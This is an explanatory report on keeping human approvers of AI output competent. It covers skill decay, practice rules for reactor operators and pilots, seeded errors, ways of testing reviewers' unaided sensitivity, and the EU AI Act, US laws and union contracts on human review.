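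Some work hardly needs expert reviewers, human or AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives the example of mathematical proofs, which people can check without knowing how an AI found them. Ordinary software can check a proof written in a formal language, although a person still has to confirm that it proves the intended statement. The case for keeping human experts is much stronger for work such as business strategy, where nobody can quickly test the answer.

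### When losing the skill is worth it

In Gan and Gan's example, the organisation with the excellent checker isn't making a mistake when it stops practising, because it pays for all the harm its errors cause and knows how fast skill fades. Both organisations start from the same point, but the combined cost of errors, practice and training is about 60 percent lower for this one than for the one with the weak checker. Gan and Gan conclude that their model gives no general reason to keep humans doing as much of the work as possible.

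Caosun and Aral reach a similar conclusion about jobs in which AI alone produces more than the worker could at full skill. Fully automating these jobs raises output permanently, even though the worker's skill falls to zero. They suggest data entry and routine correspondence as examples. They also prove that workers who control their own use of AI never fall into the trap if their skill has no value outside the job. But the proof assumes that workers correctly foresee how much skill they will lose, and many probably don't.

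Margondai and colleagues point out that Plato condemned writing because people would rely on it instead of their memories, yet few people now think literacy has made anyone less intelligent. They leave open whether generative AI will turn out the same way. A reader still has to understand what a book means, whereas AI can do much of the reasoning for its user.

The case for letting skill decline is weaker if other people bear the harm. In Gan and Gan's example with the medium checker, an organisation that pays for only 30 percent of the damage from its errors keeps far less skill, so its staff catch 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent when the checker first fails. A hospital's patients or a bank's customers might reasonably want more protection than the employer would choose.

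They might also want it because an average doesn't show whether the missed errors come all at once. Missing 8.8 percent of errors may be tolerable if they are spread over the year, but not if most of them come in one month and overwhelm the people who have to repair the damage. In the example with the excellent checker, making sure that staff could always catch at least half of the errors without it would add about 15 percent to the organisation's costs, and whether that is worth paying depends on how much harm the errors would do.

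The example may also make recovery look easier than it is. It assumes that training costs the same however little skill is left, so the staff can rebuild from almost nothing. In reality, someone has to teach them. A firm that has lost its last expert can hire a teacher as long as other firms still have experts, so letting skill go is safer for one firm than for a whole profession.

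## Can rules or job design keep approvers competent?

Keeping reviewers able to work without the machine costs money that an employer may prefer to save. In nuclear power and aviation, the law limits that choice by requiring people to do a minimum amount of work to stay qualified.

### Practice floors in nuclear power and aviation

*Conditions of licenses*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires operators of US nuclear power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, about a tenth of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under a qualified colleague's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before they resume. Gan and Gan add that every year each operator takes an operating test and practises specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

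The shifts alone may not do much to maintain skill. On an uneventful shift, an operator mostly watches instruments, the kind of work Bainbridge thought would leave people unprepared. In the drills, operators handle emergencies they might otherwise never face.

Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, within the past 90 days (the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification*). Pilots who miss the minimum must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The rule sets no minimum for flying by hand between takeoff and landing, when pilots need the navigation and fault-finding skills that pilots in Casner's experiment had trouble with.

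For that part of the flight, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied largely on advice. Its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) cited an increase in handling errors and asked airlines for more manual flying, suggesting practice when the workload was low, but airlines did not have to comply.

Three years later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but had no industry-wide data to confirm it. Of the nine airlines the office visited, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions.

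Pilots' own accounts of how often they fly by hand are not enough to show that they have kept the skill. The audit cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 percent of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. On average, their manual flying still fell short of the FAA's standard.

The official tests had gaps too. One pilot who evaluated others for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during graded checks, to reduce the chance of a mistake. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess a pilot's monitoring of the aircraft, beyond listening for the call-outs that pilots make to each other. Monitoring is most of an approver's job, so an employer testing approvers faces the same difficulty.

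EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency, also recommends that pilots practice flying by hand but does not require it. The agency asks airlines to choose the conditions carefully and to use flight data to weigh the benefits of hand flying against its drawbacks. Practicing on a real flight or a real patient can put other people at some risk.

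### Changing the job

An employer can also build practice into an approver's job without a regulator requiring it. Singh and colleagues list measures that some institutions already use, such as AI-free settings and a minimum number of unaided cases before a person gets access to AI. Most of the evidence on such measures is about how well people perform with the machine that day, not how much skill they keep.

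An approver can commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI, according to Singh and colleagues. In an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked those designs least. Judging first doesn't always prevent over-reliance. The reviewers of teaching videos described earlier did so and still accepted more than half of the planted errors.

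Translators would lose the time the machine saves if they translated a whole text first, but they could translate one paragraph of each document before opening the machine's draft. This seems a promising way to maintain skill, because they would write their own version and then compare it with another, much as Go professionals do in training.

**Seeded errors.** A seeded error is a known error that an employer plants in the work to see whether reviewers catch it. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Reviewers learn at once whether they missed something, and the employer gets an estimate of their hit rate. If an approver reviews 200 items a day and one in 100 contains a planted error, the employer will have 100 results after ten weeks.

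Planted errors take only about 1 percent of that reviewer's time, but someone has to invent believable ones and remove any the reviewer misses before they reach a customer. Planted errors also test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake the employer thought to plant. A newspaper that plants wrong dates won't learn whether its editors would notice a summary that leaves out the main point.

**Unaided shifts.** Rotating people into work without AI gives them the most direct practice, but it reduces output. The reviewers in the earlier example can approve 200 documents a day with AI or write 20 without it. One unaided day in every 20 would reduce each reviewer's output by 180 documents, or 4.5 percent.

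The evidence for rotation is mixed. Swedish radiologists who read without AI in about half of their sessions showed no sign of decline. But the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas in unaided examinations, even though they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. If those doctors were paying less attention because they had come to expect help, an occasional shift without AI may do little to maintain skills unless people treat it as training.

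Simulation can give approvers practice with rare failures on demand, without risk to customers. Gan and Gan cite medical education research that found simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. However, the FAA's auditors describe a 2013 NASA study that found pilots who learn to respond to abnormal events in predictable training sessions may not carry those responses over to real flights. Exercises for approvers should therefore vary the failures and not announce them in advance.

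**Feedback on approved items.** Employers can easily recheck the items a reviewer rejected, but the errors a reviewer missed are among the items the reviewer approved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore counts reviewing both agreements and disagreements with the AI as part of good oversight.

Finding the errors a reviewer missed takes a lot of work. Suppose software makes errors in 1 percent of items, and a reviewer catches 60 percent of them and wrongly rejects 2 percent of correct items. A second person would have to recheck about 240 approved items, on average, to find one error. US rules for laboratories that screen cervical smears nevertheless require a second look at 10 percent or more of the cases screeners judge normal. An easier step is to send each customer complaint to the person who approved the item. The studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined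 suggest that such feedback helps people decide when to overrule a machine, but nobody seems to have tested whether it preserves unaided skill.

**Limits on volume.** The same laboratory rules limit a screener to 100 slides in 24 hours. A similar cap on insurance reviews would rule out 1.2-second decisions, but slower reviews cost more. In the earlier example with a 5 percent error rate, a review costs $3 and catches 60 percent of errors. If the employer halves the pace, each review costs $6 and must catch 90 percent of errors for the employer to be as well off as before.

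Giving approvers more time may not help enough, since making people wait before they answered did not remove the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss problems more often when they are rare. A cap on review volume prevents the most careless reviewing, but it doesn't give approvers practice at doing the work themselves.

### How to test a reviewer

To test whether a rule or job design keeps approvers competent, an employer needs cases that the approvers have never seen and that independent experts have already judged. Some cases should contain errors and others should not. Each approver judges one set with the AI and a comparable set without it.

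The clean cases matter as much as the faulty ones, because a reviewer can raise their hit rate just by rejecting more cases. A reviewer who knows about the test may become stricter than usual, and only false alarms on the clean cases would show that the extra hits didn't come from skill.

Gan and Gan show how to separate what the reviewers know from what the software adds. In their example, reviewers catch 50 percent of errors without the software and 91.1 percent with it, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent both times. Their sensitivity is 1.645 without the software and 2.993 with it. Since the squares of sensitivities add up in the model, the software contributes:

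2.993² − 1.645² ≈ 6.25

The employer then tests the software alone on the same cases. If the reviewers make full use of it, its sensitivity should be √6.25, or 2.5. If it scores higher, some of its evidence is going to waste. The reviewers may be noticing the same errors as the software, or they may be deferring to it and adding little of their own. The calculation works best if the software gives a graded score rather than just a pass or fail.

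A useful test has to be fairly long. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 for reviewers like these, so a reviewer who scores 1.645 could plausibly have a true d′ between about 1.15 and 2.15. Raising the number of clean cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16, because false alarms are rare and estimating their rate takes many clean cases.

Detecting a decline is harder because both the earlier and the later score are uncertain. With 100 cases of each kind in both tests, a reviewer's sensitivity would have to fall by about 0.7 before chance became an unlikely explanation. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, that is a drop from catching half of the errors to catching about a quarter. An employer who waited for a result that clear from one reviewer would wait too long. By averaging 25 reviewers' results, the employer could detect a fall of about 0.14,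 provided the reviewers all changed by a similar amount.

Test conditions can also make people look more skilled than they are at work, which may be why the American radiologists missed far fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic. Planting errors in everyday work avoids some of this problem if reviewers can't tell them from real ones. But reviewers normally have the AI's help at work, so the employer also needs to plant errors during shifts when they work without it.

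Gan and Gan suggest a rule for approvers modelled on the one for reactor operators. Each approver would do a minimum amount of unaided checking and take a regular unaided test, and anyone who fell below the minimum would return to the job under supervision. The employer would set the minimum based on how much practice people need to catch a chosen share of errors. This is better than copying another industry's required hours, but for most jobs nobody yet knows how much practice people need.

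### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law requires competent overseers but doesn't set a minimum amount of practice for them. *Article 14*, the European Commission's consolidated text of that part of the AI Act, requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, policing and education. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias.

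The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give those people the support they need.

Neither article says how those people should stay competent, as Gan and Gan point out. An employer could appoint an excellent reviewer and, ten years later, still rely on skills the reviewer has not used since being appointed. A regulator could argue that the reviewer no longer has the necessary competence, but the articles don't specify a test for this.

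Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act focuses on the makers of AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. If an employer expects 300 decisions an hour, for instance, a manufacturer's warning about over-reliance won't give the reviewer time to think.

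These duties don't apply yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The amendment also softened a broader duty on training. Employers previously had to ensure that staff were sufficiently literate in AI, and now have to take measures to support that literacy.

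### US laws and union contracts

American states have passed a variety of laws that keep a person involved in decisions. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, sorts these laws and bills into four groups. They differ a good deal in how much of the original work they leave to people:

| What the law or bill requires | Example | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
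| Some human review | A 2025 Virginia law on critical criminal justice decisions | Possibly very little |
| Authority over the AI | A 2026 California bill on critical infrastructure | Review the output, with the power to override it |
| An independent evaluation | A 2026 California bill on hiring, firing and promotion | Gather separate evidence about the worker |
| Tasks reserved for people | A 2026 Illinois bill on nursing assessments and care plans | Perform the task |

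In health insurance, Washington passed a law in 2026 that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a benefit. A 2025 Texas law goes further and prohibits using algorithms to deny benefits at all. A doctor in Washington could still end up approving denials full-time, while the Texas law seems to leave the decision itself to people.

Laws that require an independent evaluation or reserve whole tasks for people would probably do the most to preserve skill, because people can't comply without doing some of the work. These laws also reduce output the most, and could leave patients worse off if the machine is better at the task. None of the examples Khan describes sets a minimum amount of practice or requires a test of the reviewer's unaided skill.

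Weak laws may even encourage careless reviewing. Khan notes that some bills would exempt a business from disclosing its use of AI if a person had reviewed the document, so a business could avoid disclosure by having someone glance at it. Other proposals are meant to protect reviewers from pressure and blame. An earlier version of the California infrastructure bill would have banned performance targets that may push workers to accept an AI's recommendations, and another California bill would protect health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm.

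Unions have negotiated similar protections, and Khan thinks their contracts are useful templates for legislation. The contract that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike prevents studios from treating AI-generated text as source material. A studio therefore can't give a writer a machine's draft and then reduce the writer's credit by calling the work a revision.

Contracts can also protect human review. In late 2025, an arbitrator ruled that the news organisation Politico had broken its union contract, partly by publishing AI-written summaries of live political events without the human oversight that the contract required. Such a clause can preserve an editor's job, but whether the editor stays skilled depends on the work the job involves.

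### Do oversight laws ask the impossible?

The most influential criticism of these laws is that people can't do what the laws require. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 documents, including laws, bills and official guidance. Some forbid decisions made by software alone, others stress an official's discretion to overrule the software, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input. Green concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people can't reliably provide any of these forms of oversight.

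In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, participants predicted how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the algorithm alone.

Green argues that oversight rules can do harm. An agency can buy a faulty algorithm, have a caseworker approve its decisions and assure the public that a person is in control. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve both before the agency could use the algorithm.

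Much of this evidence concerns predictions that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Green's conclusion is less convincing for approvers who can check the output directly, such as an editor with the source article at hand.

Defenders of human review can also reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person who can change the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of Indian ration shops, where people were denied food through the Aadhaar digital identity system and no identifiable person was effectively responsible.

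This is a good argument for appeals, but a weaker one for having someone approve every decision in advance. People who appeal usually have a reason to think the decision was wrong, so errors are probably more common among appealed decisions than among all decisions. About half of the appeals against YouTube's removals succeeded in spring 2020, when the company relied heavily on automated filters. A reviewer who hears appeals also gets information that the machine may not have had. Accountability still requires a reviewer who understands the system and has the power to change its decision.

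The other reply is that better design can make oversight work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that overseers need enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Cigna's doctors, for example, had the power to reject a denial but no time to read the patient's file. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of the overseer's work an overlooked part of the problem.

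The Swedish breast-screening trial supports this reply, because radiologists who examined each scan before seeing the AI's marks found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without AI. Green's proposal would allow human oversight in such cases, where evidence supports it. The disagreement is mainly about whether lawmakers should require human review before anyone has shown that it works.

### Has anything preserved skill for years?

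No published study seems to have shown that any of these rules or design measures preserves unaided skill over years of working with AI. The reactor and pilot rules have been in force for decades, but they apply to nearly everyone in those jobs, so researchers have no obvious comparison group. Reactor operators may stay competent because of the required shifts, the annual tests or the way plants choose their staff.

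Researchers have barely documented the loss of skill, so it is also hard to prove that a measure prevents it. Margondai and colleagues describe the field evidence that AI erodes skill as one contested observational study (the Polish one) and some small or correlational findings.

Aviation could provide a better comparison. According to EASA, some European airlines require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. Researchers could test pilots from both kinds of airline in a simulator when they join and every year afterwards, with the automation off and some instruments faulty. Pilots who enjoy flying by hand may choose airlines that allow it, which could bias the results. An employer with many reviewers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning who works shifts without automation.
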